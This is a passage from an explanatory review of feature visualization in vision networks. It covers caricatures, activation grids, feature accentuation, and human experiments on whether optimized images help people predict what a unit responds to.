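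Later caricatures often use the dot-cosine objective, with the photograph's activations as the target. Lucid's function for this lets users set the power of the cosine. One Lucid notebook sets it to 0, which leaves the plain dot product. Units that were at zero in the photograph can then take any value without affecting the score. With a positive power, activating those units lowers the score, so the caricature should contain fewer features that the layer didn't detect in the photograph.

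Caricatures are sometimes called "feature inversion", which can be confusing. Lucid's caricature function is named `feature_inversion`, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses the term for maximizing similarity to a reference image's activations. The paper does this for the penultimate layer of a vision transformer, to show what is left of an image after earlier layers have discarded some of its details.

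### Inversion, caricature and DeepDream

Suppose a photograph has the activation (3, 1) at some position. After a few steps, the image being optimized has (4, 3) there, because the second channel was easier to raise. Each objective now pushes the activation in a different direction:

| Objective | Gradient at (4, 3) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion (half the squared distance) | (−1, −2) | Returns to (3, 1) and stops |
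| Caricature, dot product | (3, 1) | Raises both channels, mainly the first |
| Caricature, dot-cosine with $p = 2$ | (3.8, −0.5) | Raises the first and lowers the second |
| DeepDream (half the sum of squares) | (4, 3) | Raises both in their current proportions |

A search that starts from the photograph begins at (3, 1), where both kinds of caricature and DeepDream have the same gradient, (3, 1). Their gradients differ only once the ratio between the channels changes. DeepDream takes its weights from the current image, so its weight on the second channel has tripled to 3 by the time the activation reaches (4, 3). The dot-product caricature still gives that channel a weight of 1. DeepDream can therefore drift toward something that the photograph barely activated, while a caricature's target stays fixed.

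### Do caricatures depend on the choice of axes?

In *Research: Caricatures*, an unpublished note on GitHub, Olah describes caricatures as "basis-free". Rotating activation space would change which directions count as neurons, and so change every neuron's picture, but wouldn't change a caricature. This should make caricatures useful for networks whose features don't match single neurons.

The claim about rotation is correct. If a rotation $Q$ changes the activation $h$ to $Qh$ and the target $y$ to $Qy$, their dot product is

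$$(Qh) \cdot (Qy) = h^\top Q^\top Q\, y = h \cdot y$$

A rotation also preserves lengths, so the cosine stays the same, and every image gets the same score as before. The squared distance in inversion and the sum of squares in DeepDream don't change either, so caricatures aren't unique in this respect. (This applies to the activations that the objective reads, not to a rotation inside the network before a ReLU.)

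Mahendran and Vedaldi's formula keeps only positive activations, so it loses this property when applied before ReLU. For example, it turns the activation (3, −1) into the target (3, 0), which ignores the second channel. If the activation is first rotated by 45°, both values are positive and the formula keeps them. Rotating back then gives the target (3, −1), which rewards lowering the second channel. This problem doesn't arise after ReLU, because no activations are negative.

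Rescaling a channel also changes the caricature. Suppose the photograph's activation is (3, 1), and someone multiplies the second channel by 10 and divides the next layer's weights on it by 10. The network's outputs stay the same for every image, but the target becomes (3, 10):

| Image | Activation | Score | Activation after rescaling | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | **15** | (5, 0) | 15 |
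| B | (0, 6) | 6 | (0, 60) | **600** |

The score in effect squares the second channel's activations, so making them 10 times larger makes that channel's contribution to the score 100 times larger. Multiplying the score by the cosine doesn't help, because the cosine also favours A before the rescaling and B afterwards.

Whitening does solve the problem for the dot product. If $M$ is the matrix of average products between channels, the whitened score is $h^\top M^{-1} y$. Any invertible linear change $B$ turns $h$ into $Bh$, $y$ into $By$ and $M$ into $BMB^\top$, so the new score is

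$$h^\top B^\top (BMB^\top)^{-1} B y = h^\top M^{-1} y$$

This covers rescaling as well as rotation, and may be one reason whitening improved the pictures in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. But the caricature then depends on the photographs used to estimate $M$.

### Comparing networks

Olah also argues that caricatures let us compare networks. A neuron in one network usually has no obvious counterpart in another, so we learn little from comparing their pictures side by side. Olah and Satyanarayan had identified this problem in 2018, when they suggested comparing models as future work. Caricatures don't require matching neurons, because both networks receive the same photograph.

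This is a good argument for trying caricatures, but the note doesn't test it and leaves controlled experiments on architectures, datasets and preprocessing as next steps. Someone comparing networks would still have to choose which layers to compare, and the scale of the channels could affect the result even for layers at similar depths.

The pictures can also differ for reasons that have little to do with what each network detects. When Mahendran and Vedaldi maximized single filters, they got more saturated colours from VGG-VD-16 than from VGG-M, and thought this was probably because VGG-VD-16 has no normalization layers. Caricatures could easily show the same difference. An adversarially trained network would probably give clearer caricatures than an ordinary one, but this wouldn't mean the ordinary network detects less.

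Comparing two images in the same layer of one network avoids most of these problems. The blog post *adv example caricatures* uses caricatures this way to examine how each layer responds to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that fool a classifier.

Olah also recommends caricatures for debugging. If pictures of a network's neurons are unreadable but its caricatures are clear, the neurons were probably poor targets. If both are unreadable, the fault is more likely in the optimization or in how the software prepares the image.

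### Activation grids

A caricature is a single image, so neighbouring positions have to share its pixels. An activation grid avoids this by giving every position its own picture. Olah and Satyanarayan take the activation vector at each position, use it as a direction to maximize, and arrange the resulting pictures in the layout of the photograph. In InceptionV1, the grids show edges in early layers and more complex shapes and parts of objects in later ones.

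The length of a target barely affects its picture, so a weak activation can look as vivid as a strong one. To show activation strength, Olah and Satyanarayan also made a version in which the area of each cell depends on the length of its activation vector.

Lucid's *Activation Grids* notebook makes a grid for module 4d from a photograph of a dog and a cat. The module has 14 × 14 positions, so the grid needs 196 pictures. If the software optimizes them independently, one dog's snout may face left and the next may face right, because the activation vector allows both. To make the pictures more consistent, the notebook factorizes the activations into six groups and builds picture $i$ as

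$$P^i = \sigma\Big(0.7\,U^i + 0.5 \sum_{j=1}^{6} g_{ij}\, S^j\Big)$$

Here $U^i$ is unique to that position, $S^j$ is shared by all positions in proportion to how much of group $j$ they contain, and $g_{ij}$ is that amount, scaled so that its largest value for each group is 1. To save memory, each step uses only 64 randomly chosen positions.

As in an interpolation, some of the consistency comes from the shared part, so snouts that all face the same way aren't evidence about the network.

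A cell can also show something from elsewhere in the photograph, because the receptive fields in module 4d are much larger than a cell. Each picture represents everything detected at its position, which makes the separate concepts hard to tell apart, as Olah and Satyanarayan note.

### Exaggerating what matters to one unit

A researcher who wants to know why a photograph activated one unit may not need to see everything else the layer detected. In his note, Olah mentions promising early results with "attributive caricatures" but doesn't define them. The method Hamblin and colleagues use for maximally tense images seems to be a developed version of the idea. They use the contributions that the photograph's activations make to the unit, rather than the activations themselves, as the target of the dot-cosine objective.

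Suppose a layer has channels for fur, wheels and sky, with activations (5, 2, 4), and the gradient of a later unit with respect to these channels is (0, 3, 0.5). Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives the contributions (0, 6, 2). An ordinary caricature gives fur the largest weight, while an attributive caricature gives it none and mainly exaggerates the wheels.

Hamblin and colleagues start the optimization from either noise or the photograph. Starting from the photograph makes it easier to see which parts the optimization exaggerated.

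### Feature accentuation

Hamblin, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, maximize the unit directly but penalize the image for moving too far from the photograph. If $f$ is the unit's activation and $A$ is now an early layer, the objective is

$$f(\tau(x)) - \lambda\, \big\| A(\tau(x)) - A(\tau(x_0)) \big\|$$

where $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise, the same for both images. The software averages the objective over 16 such crops at every step. The second term is the distance from feature inversion, without the square, so the method combines activation maximization with a partial inversion.

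Measuring the distance in pixels worked less well, because it left faint patterns across the whole image. To see why, consider three images with four grey pixels each:

| Image | Pixels | Pixel distance from the dark image | Differences between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Light | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.20 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Striped | 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 |

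Measured by pixel differences, the striped image is closer to the dark one than the light image is. But people notice stripes much more than a slight change in brightness, and an early layer with edge detectors also responds to them. Penalizing the distance between activations in such a layer discourages faint patterns and mostly confines the changes to relevant parts of the photograph. The same penalty in a late layer allows distortions, because many different images have similar activations there.

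If the strength $\lambda$ is too low, new content appears all over the image, and if it is too high, nothing visible changes. In a test with 50 photographs, the useful range was similar across photographs for each network but differed a lot between InceptionV1 and VGG11. Using the same $\lambda$ for two networks could therefore make one seem to respond more strongly to a photograph.

A change in the picture doesn't prove that the feature was already there. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, parts of a school bus appeared, although the original photograph strongly inhibited that class. Conversely, a photograph that already shows the feature perfectly may hardly change. The researchers therefore recommend hiding changes in regions that contributed little to the unit in the original photograph. They judge each region's contribution against those in many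 other photographs, because if they compared regions only within one photograph, some region would stand out even if the feature were absent.

### Evidence for feature accentuation

The researchers tested whether accentuated images pass through the network the way photographs do. They took 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes, accentuated the correct class in each, and measured how strongly the resulting image's activations correlated with those of other photographs in the class. Ordinary feature visualizations had low correlations in most layers. With a moderate $\lambda$, accentuated images correlated with the photographs more strongly than the photographs did with one another.

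One reason could be that an ordinary photograph contains incidental details, such as an unusual background, while exaggerating the class makes an image more typical. This would also explain why, as *Feature Accentuation* points out, an image can score well here without closely following the activations of its source photograph. The result shows that the network processes these images normally, but it is weaker evidence that the images explain the network's response to the original photograph.

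The method can suggest why a model misclassifies an image. InceptionV1 classified a photograph of a barber shop as a truck, and accentuating "truck" turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. In an archery photograph classified as a chainsaw, the arrows' orange tips resembled a chainsaw's handle and their grey shafts resembled its blade. These explanations are plausible, but the paper doesn't test them. One test would be to remove the curtain and see whether the classification changes.

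The paper also includes an experiment with about 300 people and 50 units from module 4e. For each unit, the researchers selected a photograph that activated it strongly but was unlike the photograph that activated it most. Participants had to pick which of two photographs similar to the selected one would also activate the unit.

| Explanation shown | Correct answers | Units for which it was best |
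|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 17 |
| The unit's top photograph | 55.9% | 14 |
| Accentuated image | 58.4% | 22 |

The accentuated images did best, with a reported p-value of 0.021. But their lead over the top photographs is only 2.5 percentage points, and the reported standard errors are about 5 points. The choice of photographs also deliberately put the top photograph at a disadvantage, because the method is meant for cases where that photograph isn't a good guide. The result therefore doesn't apply to a unit's more typical images.

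### Uses since 2025

In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) use feature accentuation to test models of neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. They fit a linear model to the responses at each recording site, which gives a direction for that site (Prince, 2025). Accentuating photographs along that direction to different degrees produces a series of images for which the model predicts different responses.

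This is a stricter test than predicting responses to ordinary photographs, where a model can succeed with the wrong features. If most birds in the photographs sit on branches, a model that relies on branches may predict a bird-selective neuron quite well. Accentuating that model's direction would add branches, and the neuron's response to them would reveal the mistake. Prince and colleagues conclude that the method reveals differences between models that their scores on natural images don't show.

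*Interpreting distributed population codes with feature-accentuated visual encoding models* applies accentuation to models of fMRI voxels. It studies how different parts of the visual system represent the same complex photograph, rather than looking for the images that best activate each brain region.

Gu and colleagues alter images with a method closely related to accentuation. It works with latents for single patches and for the class token, a vector that summarizes the whole image in a vision transformer. The network that generates the images can't use the class token directly, so they look for changes to the patches that would affect it.

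They first compute the gradient $g_p$ of the class-token latent with respect to each patch $p$. They then score each patch latent $k$, with activation $z_{p,k}$ and decoder vector $d_k$, by

$$\sum_p \big| z_{p,k}\,(g_p \cdot d_k) \big|$$

A patch latent scores highly if it is active in the photograph and affects the class-token latent. Gu and colleagues keep the highest-scoring latents and move the patches along a weighted combination of those latents' decoder vectors. They report more stable visual changes than from moving the patches along the gradient itself. The scores also show which patch-level patterns support the class-token latent, which the picture alone might not reveal.

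## Do these images help people predict what a unit does?

A picture can look meaningful but reveal little about the unit. One way to check is to have people use the picture to predict how the unit responds to new images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. If people are right 50% of the time without a picture and 80% with one, the picture's utility is 30 percentage points.

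### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first test of this kind on a network's intermediate layers. The test used the channel objective on InceptionV1. Ten participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that produced very low activation, then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation ranking, which made the task as easy as possible.

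Optimized pictures helped participants, but ordinary photographs helped more. Participants were right 82% of the time with optimized pictures, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% without any reference images. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimized pictures. In a second experiment with 23 people, the accuracy gap was wider, with 72% for optimized pictures and 91% for photographs. With only one strongly activating image as a guide, accuracy was about 64% for an optimized picture and 73% for a photograph.

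Experts did no better than laypeople. Channels that Olah and colleagues had picked out as interpretable were only slightly easier to predict than random ones, and the difference wasn't significant. But the experiments had so few participants that they could have missed a moderate difference.

These scores probably overstate how much people can learn from the maximized images alone. Three participants said the minimally activating images had been important to their decisions, and accuracy in the second experiment tended to be higher when the references included them. Seeing these images may help because people struggle to predict what inhibits a direction in later layers, as Hamblin and colleagues found.

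Participants can also do well on the task by recognizing the right kind of photograph, which is easier than knowing what the channel detects. Suppose a channel responds to dogs' eyes. Its top photographs all show dogs, so a participant who looks for another dog will usually be right. An optimized image of only eyes shows what the channel detects more precisely, but it may be less helpful for picking the right photograph.

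### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which looking for an object such as a dog doesn't help. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a different 90 × 90 pixel square covered. Covering one square lowered the channel's mean activation as much as possible, while covering the other lowered it as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

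The pictures again came from the channel objective on InceptionV1. Each of five groups had 50 online participants:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimized pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, in any of three versions | 66–67% |

Photographs no longer had an advantage, as one would expect if it had come partly from recognizing the subject. But the optimized pictures helped by only 7 points, and simple rules that ignored the channel did almost as well. For example, choosing the copy with the main object uncovered was right 63% of the time.

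One of the three photograph groups saw five photographs together with four optimized pictures. This combination, which researchers often recommend, didn't improve accuracy. Another group saw photographs with everything blurred except the patch that affected the channel most. This group did no better either, although the blurring should have made the task much easier. Two of the researchers took the test and beat the online participants by only 1 to 6 points, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Some channels may be hard to understand from any set of images.

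The squares also limit what the task can measure. A square of fixed size may cover only half of a large pattern, or only one of many small ones. Covering one of many barely changes the channel's mean, and people did tend to do worse when the two copies of the image had similar activations. A picture made for the central neuron shows the pattern once instead of repeating it, so it might make it easier to judge what the square has to cover. Borowski and colleagues had suggested testing single neurons and combinations of units, but the 2021 study tested only channels.

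### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, returned to the first task with nine networks, from InceptionV1 to recent models such as ConvNeXt and CLIP. They chose 84 units at random from each network and recruited at least 63 participants per network. (Klindt and colleagues used the results to check whether LPIPS matches human judgment.)

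With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to understand than InceptionV1. Larger networks and larger training sets didn't help. Optimized pictures were less useful than photographs in every network tested with both. The researchers made no optimized pictures for vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method. The pictures helped significantly more for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, which fits the recognizable patterns that Engstrom and colleagues got from such networks. Photographs were still far better for the adversarially trained network.

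The strongest evidence against the usefulness of these images came from a slightly harder task. For two versions of ResNet-50, the researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activation. Accuracy fell close to chance when people had optimized pictures as references, and it also dropped sharply when they had photographs. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of others do, so the optimized pictures seem to help people with only a tiny fraction of images.

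One possible explanation is that less extreme photographs activate the unit for a different reason. The researchers argue against this because the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, but a smooth distribution can still mix several causes. CLIP's "Ghana" unit, for example, seems to have different causes for its strongest and its medium activations. If many units are like this, a maximized picture may correctly show what causes a unit's strongest activations and still be a poor guide to the rest.

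### Do pictures and photographs take the same path?

If a picture shows what makes a network recognize a cat, it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this with pictures for InceptionV1's class units, read just before softmax. At each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for two images. They averaged it over three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class ($s_{\text{same}}$), two photographs of different classes ($s_{\text{diff}}$), and a photograph with an optimized picture for its class ($s_{\text{vis}}$). They then rescaled the result:

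$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

If the three correlations were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.35, the score would be (0.35 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25. A score of 1 means the picture resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

The score was around 0 for the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images.

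The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Optimization is supposed to leave out things that merely appear alongside cats, such as sofas, so some difference from photographs is desirable. Geirhos and colleagues accept differences in simple features like edges, but the score was also low in layers that detect parts of objects, which is harder to excuse. The test also covers only class units, and a picture for a channel in the middle of the network might score better because fewer layers separate the channel from the pixels.

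A high score wouldn't prove that a picture is a good explanation either. Model metamers match a photograph's activations at a late layer but can be unrecognizable to people. *Feature Accentuation* reports high correlations with photographs on a similar test, but its images have an advantage because they start out as photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations are misleading but its behaviour on photographs is almost unchanged.

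### What a maximum can guarantee

Even finding the exact images that maximize and minimize a unit's activation $f$ would leave a lot unknown about its response to other images. Suppose someone uses these two images and their activations to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$. Guessing halfway between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, if one knows only that $f$ comes from a neural network, no other way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error. The two images and their activations also can't guarantee a correct answer about whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

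Two invented units show why. Each takes an image with a single pixel between 0 and 1:

| Unit | Lowest activation | Highest activation | Activation at $x = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^{10}$ | 0, at $x = 0$ | 1, at $x = 1$ | 0.001 |
| $1 - (1-x)^{10}$ | 0, at $x = 0$ | 1, at $x = 1$ | 0.999 |

Both units have the same minimal and maximal images, and their activations always rise as the pixel gets brighter, but they respond to a grey pixel in opposite ways.

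Knowing that the unit is linear solves the problem for images with one pixel but not for images with two. The units $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ both have their lowest output for the image (0, 0) and their highest for (1, 1). But for the image (1, 0), the first outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1.

This last result depends on how the search limits the image. Geirhos and colleagues let each pixel vary separately between 0 and 1. Erhan and colleagues instead limited the image's overall length. Under that limit, the best image for a linear unit is a scaled copy of its weights, so the two units would have different pictures. Changing the limit does not solve the problem for nonlinear units.

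The theorems apply whichever objective is chosen, because $f$ can be a channel, a direction or a class probability. But they describe the worst case. Trained networks don't contain units designed to mislead the viewer, and the 82% accuracy in the first experiment shows that the pictures can be informative in practice. The theorems do rule out trusting a picture without other evidence, such as the unit's weights or its responses to real images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always combining it with other methods such as dataset examples.

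### Better pictures

Most of these experiments used the 2017 method from *Feature Visualization*, so one reply is that its pictures just weren't good enough. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that on a vision transformer it produces images with far more high-frequency content than photographs have. Their alternative, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall:

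$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\, e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds up the waves. MACO fixes the magnitudes $r$ at their average over ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases $\varphi$, because people rely mainly on phase to recognize objects.

Fel and colleagues used MACO and an older method to make pictures that maximized the logits of 500 classes in each of three networks, then gave the pictures to six other classifiers. These recognized the intended class in 48 to 97% of the MACO pictures and 20 to 64% of the older method's pictures, depending on the networks. The more realistic pictures didn't have the highest logits. In one vision transformer, leaving out MACO's random crops and noise raised the average logit from about 5 to about 12 but made the pictures less realistic.

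They then tested pictures for 19 class logits on people, using a version of the task with covered photographs. In a pilot with squares placed as in the 2021 study, people were right 83% of the time without seeing any of these pictures, often because one square covered only background. For the main experiment, the researchers moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

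Among 174 participants, both versions of MACO improved accuracy significantly compared with showing no pictures, while the older method didn't. The version with a mask that hides unimportant areas doubled the odds of a correct answer, and the version without the mask multiplied them by about 2.5. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without pictures would be right about 75% of the time with the masked version and 79% with the unmasked one.

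This is good evidence that the method of synthesis matters. But someone who recognizes a crocodile in the picture can work out that covering the crocodile will lower the logit, and the word "crocodile" might have helped just as much. The experiment didn't include a group that saw only the class name, or one that saw photographs. Fel and colleagues also warn that a realistic picture isn't necessarily a good explanation, because showing a false association may require an image that looks unnatural. Zhou and colleagues, who steer an image generator instead, argue that hand-designed constraints can introduce their own biases.

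*VITAL* changes the objective as well as the method, matching the activations of reference photographs instead of maximizing the unit's activation. On a ResNet-50, CLIP recognized the intended class in 67% of VITAL's class pictures, compared with 13% for MACO and 69% for real photographs. The 58 participants in a study also rated VITAL's pictures higher and described them more accurately.

Görgün and colleagues ran a second study in which 42 people did the task with covered photographs, for four class units and nine inner neurons of a ResNet-50:

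| Method | Class units | Inner neurons |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion, which works only for classes | 100% | no pictures |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Method from *Feature Visualization* | 90.5% | 87.3% |

These scores are much higher than the 67% from 2021, but Görgün and colleagues don't report how well people did without pictures. If their photographs were as easy as those in the MACO pilot, people might have gotten many of the answers right without the pictures. The differences are also small in absolute terms. For the class units, the percentages would correspond to 42, 39 and 38 correct out of 42.

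The comparison on inner neurons may also have put the older methods at a disadvantage. Across 90 neurons, Görgün and colleagues measured how often an optimized picture activated the neuron more than one of its 50 top photographs did. VITAL's pictures did so 56% of the time, MACO's 26% and the older method's 31%. This is odd, because MACO and the older method maximize the activation and VITAL doesn't. Geirhos and colleagues found that optimized pictures usually activate a unit far more than photographs do. The searches for MACO and the older method may therefore have missed images that activate the neurons much more strongly.

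VITAL also builds its pictures for inner neurons from the photographs that activate them most, but the study didn't test whether the pictures help people more than those photographs do. People might do just as well by looking at the photographs directly.

### Varying the objective

Nearly all of this evidence concerns channels and class units. No published study, including those from 2025 and 2026, seems to have compared people's predictions for different objectives while keeping the synthesis method fixed. The table above comes closest, because it has two kinds of target for each method. But the class units and inner neurons were tested with different photographs and questions, so the lower scores for inner neurons don't show that they are worse targets.

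There is less evidence on directions. The human experiments on cluster centres used only photographs. Colin and colleagues tested latents from sparse autoencoders, but they showed optimized pictures only together with photographs and heatmaps, so we can't tell from their scores what the optimized pictures added. MACO and VITAL can both visualize directions, but neither method's human study included any.

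There is even less evidence for joint objectives. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* uses MACO to maximize the sum of several units, but it uses the network, not people, to test whether the picture belongs to the right class. For objectives based on a particular photograph, the main evidence is the experiment in *Feature Accentuation*, where the images did only slightly better than a unit's top photograph. Nobody appears to have run a prediction test on ordinary caricatures.

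A fair comparison would have to define a correct answer, which also depends on the objective. In the earlier example with nine positions, a participant asked which image activates the unit more should choose the one clear copy for the central neuron, but the four weaker copies for the channel's mean. A study that showed people neuron pictures but scored their answers by the channel's mean would count some correct readings of the pictures as mistakes.
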